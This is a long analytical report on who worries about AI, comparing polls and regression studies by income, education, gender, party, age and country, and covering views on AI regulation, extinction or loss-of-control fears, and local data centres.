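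The workers most exposed to AI are not consistently the most afraid for their jobs. White-collar workers worry more about their own jobs than blue-collar workers do, but higher-income workers use AI more and worry less than lower-income workers. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 62% of workers in households with incomes above $200,000 used AI in their jobs and 21% feared it would make those jobs obsolete. In households under $50,000, 11% used it and 30% had that fear.

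In Bloom and Makridis's data, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a degree, and Democrats worked in somewhat more exposed occupations. Yet 14% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a fairly weak test, since the two parties' average exposure differed by only 0.02 to 0.05 on the index, but it gives no sign that measured exposure leads to much fear.

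One reason is that the index measures what AI could speed up, and faster work can help or hurt the worker. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may take on more clients, or the firm may need fewer lawyers. So far, more workers have reported gains than job losses. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI. The 3% figure is too low because the survey leaves out people who lost a job and have not found another.

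Constantz's *Tech workers who don't embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* reports on a February 2026 Gallup survey of more than 23,000 people, including 660 who were out of work because their employer had cut their job. Only about 1% of those laid off blamed AI directly, whereas employers gave AI as the reason for about 40% of the job cuts they announced in May. Workers may not know why they lost their jobs, and companies may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales, so neither figure establishes how many jobs AI has eliminated.

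Working where AI is used seems to make people somewhat more afraid of losing their jobs. LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* (2026) reports that 18% of workers in the same February survey thought their job was likely to disappear within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Among workers whose employer had adopted AI, the share was 23%. Seeing AI arrive at their own workplace may convince people more than an economist's score does.

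### Why the better-off expected less harm, and why many now expect more

Any explanation has to account for both why people with higher incomes expect less harm from AI and why so many of them changed their view in a single year, and one that accounts for the income difference may not account for the change.

In 2025, familiarity with AI seemed to explain differences in opinion by education and income. In Quinnipiac's poll that April, 74% of people who used AI tools very often expected them to do more good than harm, against 20% of people who never used them. Better-off people used AI more. In households with incomes under $50,000, 42% of people never used it, compared with 14% in households above $200,000. Education also has a large effect on use. Bloom and Makridis estimate that graduates were 16 points more likely than workers with no college education to use AI at work several times a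 week, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that use at work rises with each level of education.

But familiarity doesn't explain the change over time, since both AI use and the expectation of harm rose between 2025 and 2026. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 31% to 54%. Any reassurance that knowledge gave people in 2025 had largely gone by 2026, when the share was almost the same among people who knew "just some" (55%) and noticeably higher only among those who knew hardly anything (61%).

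Trust in institutions does worse on the first count, because distrust of the AI industry is very common but no higher among poorer people. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers. In March, 45% of those with incomes under $50,000 said that the people leading AI's development did not represent their interests, compared with 48% of those above $200,000. Graduates said so more often than non-graduates (54% against 43%). Lower-income people are more distrustful of AI's answers, with 36% saying they can hardly ever trust them against 17% in the richest households, but that may reflect how little they use it.

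The evidence is mixed on whether growing distrust explains why better-off people changed their minds. The share saying AI's leaders did not represent them rose that year by 12 points among graduates and 8 points among non-graduates, which fits the explanation. By income, however, distrust rose most in the $50,000 to $100,000 band, by 17 points, while expectations of harm rose most in the band above, where distrust rose by only 6 points.

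The threat to office work came at the right time to explain the shift, and the 14-point rise among white-collar workers fits that explanation. But if the cause were fear for one's own job, that fear should have risen most among the people whose outlook darkened most, and it didn't. Among graduates, expected harm rose by 15 points and worry about their own jobs by 5. Among non-graduates, expected harm rose by 10 points and job worry by 11. In the poorest households, job worry rose by 5 points and expected harm didn't change. Office workers may be reacting more to what they think AI will do to their profession or their children's prospects than to any threat to their current job. There is a hint of this in the earlier Fox News poll, where employed voters thought AI was good for their current job by 51% to 39% but bad for their long-term career goals by 48% to 43%.

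Expected gains best explain why views of AI differ by income. People with more money and better jobs have more chances to benefit from AI, and the surveys suggest that many already do. In the Gallup survey that LatestLY describes, 60% of AI users in management, healthcare and technology said it had made them more productive, compared with 45% in service jobs. According to Constantz, tech workers who used AI at least monthly had a predicted layoff risk of about 6%, compared with 18% for those who used it less. Part of that difference may exist because companies gave the tools to people they already planned to keep.

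Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll allows a sharper test because it asked about areas of life that differ in how much access money buys. On health care, 66% of people in households earning over $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm, against 34% of those in households earning under $50,000. On education, where well-off parents have less reason to think AI will help their own children in particular, the figures were 34% and 26%. The income gap was four times as wide on health care, as one would expect if people judged AI by what they themselves stood to gain.

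Expected gains explain less of the change in opinion. Most AI users still report benefits at work, and in September more workers told CBS News that AI would make their jobs easier than harder. So the better-off are still gaining, but they seem to have started giving more weight to the losses, including those that money can't do much about. Quinnipiac asked about education in the same words in both years. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose by 16 points among households with incomes above $100,000 and by 5 points among the poorest.

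## How much do demographic traits explain when taken together?

A crosstab shows one trait at a time, but traits often occur together. Americans with high incomes are also more likely to have a degree and to use AI at work, and any of the three could be the reason they expect more good from it. Researchers separate these traits with regression, which predicts each person's answer from several traits at once and estimates how much each trait adds when the others stay the same.

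A gap between groups in a crosstab can disappear in a regression that controls for other traits. Suppose 40% of people who use AI worry about it and 60% of people who don't, and these rates are the same for men and women. If 70% of men and 50% of women use AI, then 46% of men will worry (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60) and 50% of women. A pollster would report a four-point gender gap, but a regression that included AI use would put the effect of being a woman at zero, because men and women with the same AI use worry equally. Women in this example are still more worried than men overall, and the regression shows that this is because fewer of them use AI.

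The simplest kind of regression is an equation:

concern = a + b₁ × woman + b₂ × age + b₃ × education + … + error

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the other traits are also numbers. A computer picks the values of a and the coefficients (the b's) that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If b₁ is 0.25 and concern runs from 0 to 4, women score on average a quarter of a point higher than men of the same age, education and so on. Researchers usually call a coefficient significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

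Explained variance, written R², measures how well all the traits predict the answers together:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R², the share of the variance in answers that traits explain, is 0 if knowing people's traits is no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 if the traits predict every answer exactly. It tends to be low for opinions, which can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. If 60% of women and 40% of men were worried, sex would explain 4% of the variance. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, the shares of women and men who were "very concerned" differed by 12 points, which comes to about 1.5%. So a low R² means that traits predict one person's view poorly, but groups may still differ by enough to matter in an election.

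### Two studies of concern in the United States

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 Americans whom the website Clearer Thinking recruited online in October 2025. They rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, such as misinformation, job losses and superintelligence, on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, so the average of the 16 ratings is a fair measure of overall concern. A regression predicted that average from 12 traits: age, gender, education, income, social class, how urban the person's area was, religiosity, spirituality, three scales of conservatism and self-rated knowledge of AI.

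Only gender and spirituality had a clear effect. Women scored 0.25 points higher than men, and concern rose by 0.12 points with each step on the spirituality scale. Age, education, income, politics and knowledge did not predict concern. All 12 traits together gave an R² of 0.08, which means that using them to guess each person's score would reduce the typical error by only about 4% compared with guessing the average every time.

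Even 0.08 is a little too high, because in a sample of 403, twelve traits with no connection to concern would produce an R² of about 0.03 by chance. The usual correction for this lowers the figure to about 0.05. A campaigner might use all 12 traits to pick out the fifth of adults who look most likely to be concerned. If half of all adults are concerned and concern follows a bell curve, an R² of 0.05 means that about 62% of that fifth would be concerned, compared with about 38% of the fifth who look least likely. That would help the campaign a bit, but more than a third of its effort would still go to people who aren't concerned.

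With only 403 people, the study is too small to rule out modest effects of age or income. A trait that mattered as much as gender, and divided people as evenly, would have had a significant effect only about three times in four, and the study could easily miss an age gap like the one Pew found in 2025. The low R² is more reliable than the result for any single trait, because it limits how much all the traits together could explain.

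A larger study reached a similar result for most traits. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, analysed a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults, drawn from a volunteer panel to match the census. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they worried about eight possible outcomes, including fake audio clips that influence an election, a robot that recommends cancer treatment, and robots that become conscious. The average rating was 4.45.

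Women scored 0.27 higher than men with the same education, income, race, religiosity, party, experience of AI and attitudes to science. Worry rose by 0.08 for each step on a seven-point scale of religiosity. It also rose very slightly with income, by 0.04 for each step. Education, race and party made no significant difference. The published results include no coefficient for age.

Palm and colleagues do not report an R², but their fit statistics imply that the model's predictions typically miss a person's score by about 1.3 points, nearly five times the gap between women and men.

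The regression also supports the polls' finding that worrying about AI is different from expecting nothing good from it. Better-educated people were no less concerned, but with each step in education, support for further development was 0.08 points higher on a seven-point scale, and agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks was 0.11 points higher. The model controls for income and ChatGPT use, so neither fully explains the link between education and optimism.

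### Fear of AI and support for regulation

Regression assumes that each trait adds its own fixed amount to the outcome. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) instead uses a Bayesian network, which lets variables influence each other in chains. Its data come from a telephone survey that the German government commissioned in June 2023, with a probability sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over.

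A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables. Each variable has a table that lists the probability of each answer, given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it. A program searches for the arrangement of arrows that best fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. The researchers ran the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey and kept the arrows that recurred often enough. They allowed arrows to run from traits such as age to opinions about AI, but not the other way round.

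From the finished network they calculated how much of the variation in an outcome Y goes with a single variable X:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The top half measures how far the average answer moves from one group to the next (from the young to the old, say), and the bottom half measures how much answers vary in total. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The figures in a column overlap, so they don't add up to a total.

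| | Sees AI as a risk or an opportunity | Fears AI will become uncontrollable | Wants legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Sex | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Education | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Income | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Voting intention | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Interest in AI | 37.3 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Belief that AI will make life easier | 49.6 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Opinion of the EU's AI rules | 0.6 | 28.6 | 32.9 |

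The larger percentages look too high to be ordinary explained variance. In the same paper, 64% of people who strongly disagree that AI will make life easier strongly agree that they fear it will become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agree that it will make life easier. If the answers are scored from 1 to 4, those results put the explained variance at about 12%, not 41%. The published figures seem to be shares of the variance the network can predict, not of all the variance. By the same conversion, age would account for less than 1% of the variance in the fear. The ranking stays the same, with beliefs about AI far ahead of every demographic trait.

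Voting intention helped explain support for AI regulation, but not fear of AI. About 90% of Germans wanted legal requirements for AI, including 94% of those who intended to vote for the left and 88% of those who intended to vote for the right. Because so many people agreed, there was little variation to explain, so voting intention can account for a fair part of it even though the two sides differ by only six points.

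Age, education and income do matter in a newer and much larger study. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On average, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares groups after the regression accounts for the other traits, several attitudes and country.

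| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over, against 18–34 | +0.60 |
| Aged 50–64, against 18–34 | +0.45 |
| High education, against low | +0.66 |
| High income, against low | +0.62 |
| Women, against men | +0.01 |
| Sees AI as a high risk, against a low risk | +0.63 |
| Knows a lot about AI, against less | +0.26 |

The gap between older and younger people is about as large as the gap between people who see AI as risky and those who see it as an opportunity. Differences across traits also add up. A well-educated high earner over 65 would score almost 1.9 points above a young person with little education and a low income, which is more than the typical spread of answers (1.63). The full model, which also includes attitudes and differences between countries, has an R² of 0.149, so demographic traits alone must explain less than 15% of the variance.

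There are two reasons to be careful with these gradients. First, the survey reached few people with little education (about 60 in the United Kingdom and 80 in South Africa), and the weighting counted some of them as more than 16 people each, so the comparison between high and low education depends heavily on a few respondents. Second, 39% of respondents failed an attention check. People who click without reading tend to answer near the middle of the scale, which is below the average of 5.28. If the young and the less educated failed more often, they would appear less keen on regulation than they are. Lundgren and Tallberg show that inattentive answers don't change the results of their main experiment, but they don't repeat this regression without those answers.

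Even if the gradients are accurate, support for regulation doesn't necessarily reflect worry. Better-off Americans are less likely than others to expect harm from AI, and people can favour rules for AI, as they do for aircraft, without much fear of either. Education probably also makes people more familiar with regulation as a way to solve problems. The study found no significant difference between occupations, which counts against the idea that support for regulation comes mainly from people whose jobs are at risk.

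### Trust, knowledge and use

Trust in science predicts concern better than most demographic traits do. Palm and colleagues asked people, on a seven-point scale, whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Concern fell by 0.17 with each step towards trust, so people at opposite ends would differ by about one point, nearly four times the gender gap. Few people are at the ends, but even a two-step difference in trust corresponds to a larger gap in concern than gender does.

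An even stronger predictor in the same study was agreement that scientists should understand all the future problems before they release more AI. Moving from one end of that scale to the other raised concern by 1.3 points. But this is partly circular, because a person who wants to hold AI back until it is safe is already expressing worry about it, just as a German who thinks AI won't make life easier is already expressing a low opinion of it. Beliefs about AI will nearly always outperform age or income in a regression, because they are so close to the attitudes researchers want to explain. General trust in science is fairer to compare with age or income, since people could hold that view before they had heard of AI.

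People who had used an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 lower on concern, about the same as the gap between men and women. Use was much more strongly linked to enthusiasm, with users scoring 0.86 higher on support for developing AI further and 0.65 higher on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Using AI seems to give people reasons to like it without removing most of their worries. As with the polls, though, the causation could run the other way.

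Findings on knowledge of AI conflict, partly because studies measure it differently. In the Clearer Thinking survey, where people rated their own knowledge, Travis M. found no linear or curved relationship with concern. Quinnipiac also used self-ratings, but found that people who claimed to know a great deal were the most likely to be very concerned. Lundgren and Tallberg instead asked three factual questions, which tested whether people could recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. The 23% who got all three right were more supportive of regulation. People who follow the news about AI will do well on such questions, and much of that news is about its dangers.

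Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either technology companies or the national government.

Attitudes are also less convenient than traits for anyone trying to organise worried people. American campaigns can look up a voter's age and address in the public record, but they would have to ask the voter about trust in science.

### The gap between women and men

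Gender predicts concern about AI more consistently than any other demographic trait in the American studies. NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men* reports a *PNAS Nexus* study in which the political scientist Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023. Respondents rated, from 1 to 10, whether the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) outweigh its benefits. Men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87. The women's average is 11% higher, which does not mean that 11% more women than men were worried.

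The table shows the gap on several questions. The last column gives the gap as a percentage of the scale's full range, so that questions with different scales can be compared.

| Study | Question | Scale | Women minus men | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | Concern about 16 problems | 0–4 | +0.25 | 6% |
| Palm and colleagues | Worry about 8 outcomes | 1–7 | +0.27 | 5% |
| Palm and colleagues | Support for developing AI further | 1–7 | −0.36 | −6% |
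| Palm and colleagues | Benefits outweigh risks | 1–7 | −0.28 | −5% |
| NDTV | Risks of generative AI outweigh benefits | 1–10 | +0.49 | 5% |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | AI requires regulation | 1–7 | +0.01 | 0% |

On every question about worry or whether AI is a good thing, women's answers are more negative than men's by about 5% or 6% of the scale. The NDTV figures are plain averages, while the others hold further traits constant, so the similarity suggests that the gap does not depend much on those traits. The gap is also closer than it looks to the 12-point gap in Quinnipiac's poll. In the study by Palm and colleagues, the gap of 0.27 is about a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers, and a shift of that size moves roughly 8% of people across any line near the middle of the scale. By Quinnipiac's figures, nearly six in ten very concerned Americans are women.

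The gap can be wider on particular topics. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports that of the 16 problems, worry about autonomous weapons had a clear link with being a woman, with a correlation of 0.17. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the explained variance, in this case about 3%.)

Unlike the gap in the invented example, the gap of 0.27 between women and men isn't explained by women using AI less, because it remained after the regression accounted for use. The regression also accounted for religiosity, education, income, party and trust in science, so these don't explain the gap either. However, the measure of use was crude, and a finer one might explain a little more.

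Attitudes to risk are a better-supported explanation. Magistro and her colleagues used lottery-style questions to measure respondents' willingness to gamble. According to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, a summary from a co-author's university, the gender gap comes partly from differences in risk orientation and partly from differences in exposure to AI, meaning how much it could disrupt a person's own life. Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works, says women were more sceptical about AI at work only when its economic outcomes were uncertain. This would be expected if women were more averse to gambles, rather than hostile to AI itself.

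Attitudes to risk would also help explain why similar gender gaps appeared over other technologies, such as nuclear power. If they help explain the gap over AI, it should narrow as people learn how AI affects jobs and wages. Quinnipiac's poll gives no sign that the gap had narrowed by March 2026, but AI's effects on work were still far from settled.

Several other explanations are harder to judge because Palm and colleagues didn't measure them in their survey. They cite earlier research suggesting that women are wary because few of them work as engineers or in AI companies, because AI can discriminate against them, or because they worry more about their children and their own safety.

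The lack of a gender gap in support for regulation may be partly due to the study's design. Lundgren and Tallberg held perceived risk constant, so they compared women with men who thought AI equally risky. If women want regulation because they see more risk, that difference would show up as an effect of perceived risk, not gender. But this can't hide much of a gap. If women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to see AI as a high risk instead of a low one, their support for regulation would be only about 0.06 points higher. The more important reason is probably that most people want AI regulated whether or not it frightens them.

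### Do the same traits matter in every country?

The regression in the seven-country study allows average support to differ between countries but assumes that age, education and income have the same effect in all of them, so it can't show whether those effects vary. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) does not make that assumption. It uses data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, interviewed from 2024 onwards for the newest round of the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The countries include the United States, Canada, Japan, Sweden, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. The question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57% of those who gave an opinion said good.

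A machine-learning model was trained on answers to 287 survey questions and tested on people who were not in its training data. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model could tell which was which 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is considerably better than demographic traits do on their own, but it took hundreds of questions about politics, religion, family and trust.

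They then trained separate models for each country, ten times over on different parts of the data, and recorded which questions were among the ten most useful. Whether people think science and technology make the world better was among them in at least half of the runs in 20 of the 24 countries, and at least once in all 24. Gender reached the same level in only five countries and year of birth in four. So the trait that stands out in the United States matters in some countries and not in others. (Being outside the top ten doesn't mean that a trait has no effect, only that at least ten other questions were more useful.)

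Flanders and Nungsari also looked for groups that might be natural supporters or opponents of AI. They sorted respondents into 11 profiles using 243 questions about values and social position, none of them about AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% among religious social traditionalists to 62% among secular people with liberal views on private life. Profile membership explained 0.70% of the variance in opinion. This rose to about 1% when they rebuilt the profiles with the same number of people from each country. Nearly all disagreement about AI was between people in the same profile, who otherwise had much in common.

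Opinions about AI don't follow the same pattern in every country. When a model was trained on 23 countries and tested on the one left out, its predictions were correct 65% of the time on average, but in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco they were little better than a coin toss, or worse. Even trust in science was a less reliable predictor in those four countries. In a group of ten mostly secular countries, including the United States, a typical step up in optimism about science made people 14 points more likely to think AI good for humanity. The effect was 8 points in ten more mixed countries, and in the other four it was slightly negative and could have been zero.

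The analysis leaves out the roughly 12% of respondents who had never heard of AI. They were concentrated in poorer countries and are probably older and less educated than average, so the results may understate how much age and education would matter if everyone had an opinion. The survey also asked for people's opinion of AI rather than how worried they were, and the two can differ.

People's preferences about AI regulation differ more by country than by class. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of proposed regulations with randomly chosen features and asked which they preferred. In the United Kingdom, people were 22 points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. The difference was 21 points in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa, 9 in Brazil, 3 in India and 1 in China, where it could be due to chance. Across all seven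 countries, well-educated high earners in professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than people with none of those advantages, but only by 8 or 9 points.

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and similarly concluded that the effects of traits such as age, gender and education depend on the social setting and the kind of AI. More than a quarter of the studies covered the United States and about a tenth covered Germany, so much of what researchers know about who worries comes from countries that may not be typical.

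## Do different AI risks worry different people?

Most of the surveys so far asked about AI in general, so a person who fears a higher electricity bill and a person who fears human extinction can both count as "concerned". If different people hold these worries, a campaign that persuades one group may not persuade another. American polls from 2026 allow a comparison on three issues: human survival and control, safety rules for AI companies, and data centres built nearby.

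Different AI risks do worry different people. Fear that AI will destroy humanity is somewhat more common on the left, but in one poll fear that AI will take control was more common on the right. Safety rules have majority support almost everywhere. Opposition to local data centres is strongest among young adults and Democrats, but it grew quickly in every age group and in both parties during 2026.

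### Human survival and loss of control

A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News also found that month that more people worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Many of the 73% therefore worry more about what people will do with AI than about losing control of it.

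Fox News (2026) asked registered voters how concerned they were that AI would eventually take control of humans. Overall, 52% were extremely or very concerned. The share was 63% among very conservative voters, 61% among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, 59% in households with incomes under $50,000, and 58% among Hispanic voters and among Republicans. If Republicans were about 45% of the sample, the share among all other voters would be about 47%, roughly 11 points lower than among Republicans.

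YouGov found the opposite in a survey that ended one day earlier. In that survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The question did not name AI.

The surveys probably clash because their questions were worded differently. They were taken too close together for news events to explain the clash. Fox News draws voters at random from a voter file and YouGov uses volunteers, but that is probably not the reason either, because the left looked more worried when Fox News used the same method for other questions. In December, Fox News found Democrats and liberals more likely than Republicans and conservatives to want careful development rather than a race with China. In April, it found that 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably, against 54% of all voters.

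YouGov asked about any technology, so some Democrats may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or fossil fuels. But Democrats and liberals are also more worried when the question names AI. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), from a conservative outlet, reports a survey of 2,064 adults that *Politico* commissioned in September on the risk of AI destroying humanity. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from the think tank that favours caution, reports whether voters agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. The table compares these results with YouGov's, in percentages.

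| Poll, 2026 | Worry | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February–March | A technology ends the human race | 46 (Democrats) | 37 (Republicans) |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Serious risk of losing control of AI | 87 (Democrats) | 82 (Republicans) |
| Blaze Media, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72 (Harris voters) | 61 (Trump voters) |
| YouGov, September | AI ends humanity | 61 (liberals) | 44 (conservatives) |

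The gap is smallest on the only question here about control. That fits the Fox News result and suggests that conservatives respond more to the idea of machines ruling people than of machines killing them, perhaps because they see loss of control as a threat to freedom or to the moral order. In YouGov's first survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to worry about technology's effect on moral values (75% against 63%), while Democrats were far more likely to worry about its effect on the environment (75% against 39%). But this is a guess based on a few questions, and the institute's 5-point gap could be due to chance.

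Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that general concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026 among liberal Democrats, while it fell 14 points among conservative Republicans. Some of the difference between the March and September polls is therefore probably a real change of opinion. A pollster could separate that change from the effect of asking different questions by putting the "take control" question to a random half of one sample and the "end humanity" question to the other half in the same week.

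These gaps are modest, and the most frightened people are equally common among both candidates' voters. In the *Politico* poll, 17% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters thought AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity, while 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a "significant" risk. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found even less difference on general risk, with 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents calling AI at least somewhat risky for society. The parties differed more on AI's benefits, which 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats saw.

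Groups that fear AI equally can still want different policies. In the *Politico* poll, 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. AI is also a low priority for most people who fear it. Jain found that only 6% of voters named it among their top two issues.

Age doesn't clearly predict who worries that AI threatens human survival. In 2023, YouGov found that 62% of under-30s and 29% of over-65s were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, so young adults' fear of extinction from AI may reflect a fear they already had. The AI Policy Institute's panel showed the opposite pattern on losing control of AI, which 77% of voters under 35 and 89% of those over 65 agreed was a serious risk. According to CBS News, whether people are optimistic or pessimistic about AI has more to do with jobs, because those who expect AI to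 take jobs are more pessimistic about everything else. Pew Research Center found that under-30s were as likely as people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, so it makes sense that other fears don't follow age closely either.

### Safety rules

Many people who aren't concerned about human survival still want rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% of adults supported the standards without that concern, which is about half of those who were not concerned or had no opinion.

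Engagious (2026), a messaging consultancy, similarly found that people supported six AI policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. It was less successful at making people worry. When it told them that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophic risks, liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

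The AI Policy Institute's June survey asked more detailed questions and seems to show a large divide by age. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on web panels over two days. The question on formal safety review described an executive order that White House officials were considering, gave one argument for it and one against, and asked whether people supported such reviews of the most advanced AI models before release. The table shows the answers to this and other questions, in percentages.

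| | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support formal safety review | 44 | 69 | 66 | 74 | 63 | 68 |
| Prefer government-led to company-led standards | 49 | 62 | 54 | 75 | 58 | 68 |
| Want a guaranteed "off switch" | 74 | 83 | 87 | 94 | 85 | 87 |
| Prefer guardrails to no regulation | 75 | 71 | 79 | 84 | 74 | 83 |
| Prefer a temporary ban on stronger AI to no regulation | 64 | 53 | 61 | 74 | 63 | 63 |
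| Prefer a temporary ban to guardrails | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 25 | 13 |
| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI | 41 | 50 | 53 | 73 | 55 | 57 |

Only 215 of the voters were under 35, and 306 were over 65. Chance could produce a gap of about 11 points between groups of that size after weighting, so it can't explain the 30-point gap on safety review. Careless answers can't explain it either. Only 8% of the younger group chose no regulation over guardrails, so at most a quarter of them could have been picking at random from the three answers. Removing them would raise the group's support for safety review only from 44% to about 48%.

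A better explanation is that the panel's young members were unusually relaxed about AI. In the last row of the table, voters over 65 are 32 points more likely than those under 35 to be concerned. In Pew's random sample, interviewed two weeks later, the gap between under-30s and over-65s was 4 points. The questions and age bands differ, but not by enough to explain such different gaps. If the young people on the panel were calmer than young Americans in general, they would also see less need for safety reviews.

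Random samples don't show young adults caring less about regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 74% of under-30s and 70% of over-65s thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 64% and 67% of the two age groups in between. The spring figures were similar, with 70% of the youngest group and 73% of the oldest. Annenberg's question is vaguer than the institute's and mentions no drawbacks, so the comparison isn't exact. But Fox News's December poll included an argument against caution, and the youngest voters were still more cautious than the oldest.

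Only the part of the institute's result about who should be in charge seems to hold up. Its younger voters were more likely to back a temporary ban on stronger AI (64%, when the alternative was no regulation) than a formal review (44%), although a ban is much stricter. The review question included a warning about giving "government officials too much control", and the ban question didn't. The December Fox News poll found a similar pattern in its random sample. Voters over 65 preferred Congress to oversee AI, while younger voters leaned towards letting the tech industry monitor itself. This is odd, since Gallup found that young people's trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was falling sharply. Young adults may think the government has done too little and still doubt that it would do the job well.

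Education makes a smaller difference. The 5-point gap between graduates and non-graduates on formal safety review could easily be due to chance, and it nearly disappears among people who gave an opinion (78% against 76%). But graduates were more supportive on most of the institute's other questions, including a bill to require safety tests, which 80% of them and 66% of non-graduates favoured. The seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among the well educated. Graduates therefore probably favour rules somewhat more, though no American random sample here confirms it.

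Graduates and non-graduates also differ on how to restrain AI. Asked to choose between a ban and guardrails, 25% of non-graduates and 13% of graduates chose the ban, a statistically significant gap. Non-graduates were no more concerned about AI than graduates, so the difference may come from how much each group trusts regulators and written rules.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how they judge the government than in whether they want rules. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, but in 2026 they were also judging a Republican president. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported safety tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of the two parties want the government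 to make human control of AI a high priority, though 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

### Data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, can use as much electricity as a town. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*).

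In the same season, Annenberg found only 49% opposed to new data centres in their area and 21% in favour. But Annenberg let people answer "neither", and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, so the two polls agree fairly well.

Annenberg asked again in the summer, and opposition had risen to 61%. The table shows the percentages who were opposed and who expected AI to be bad for the country.

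| Group | Oppose local data centres, spring | Oppose local data centres, summer | Expect AI to be bad for the country, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 58 | 70 | 47 |
| 30–49 | 52 | 60 | 42 |
| 50–64 | 45 | 58 | 40 |
| 65 and over | 41 | 57 | 30 |
| Democrats | 57 | 69 | 41 |
| Republicans | 39 | 54 | 36 |
| Did not use AI in past month | 53 | 64 | 54 |
| Heavy AI users | 48 | 60 | 29 |
| All adults | 49 | 61 | 39 |

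Young adults and Democrats were the most opposed to local data centres in both surveys. But opposition rose most among over-65s and Republicans, by 16 and 15 points, and by the second survey a clear majority of each group was opposed. Among over-65s, support fell from 33% to 17%. Opposition also rose by 12.5 points, plus or minus 3.6, among people who took part in both surveys, so the rise isn't a result of interviewing different people.

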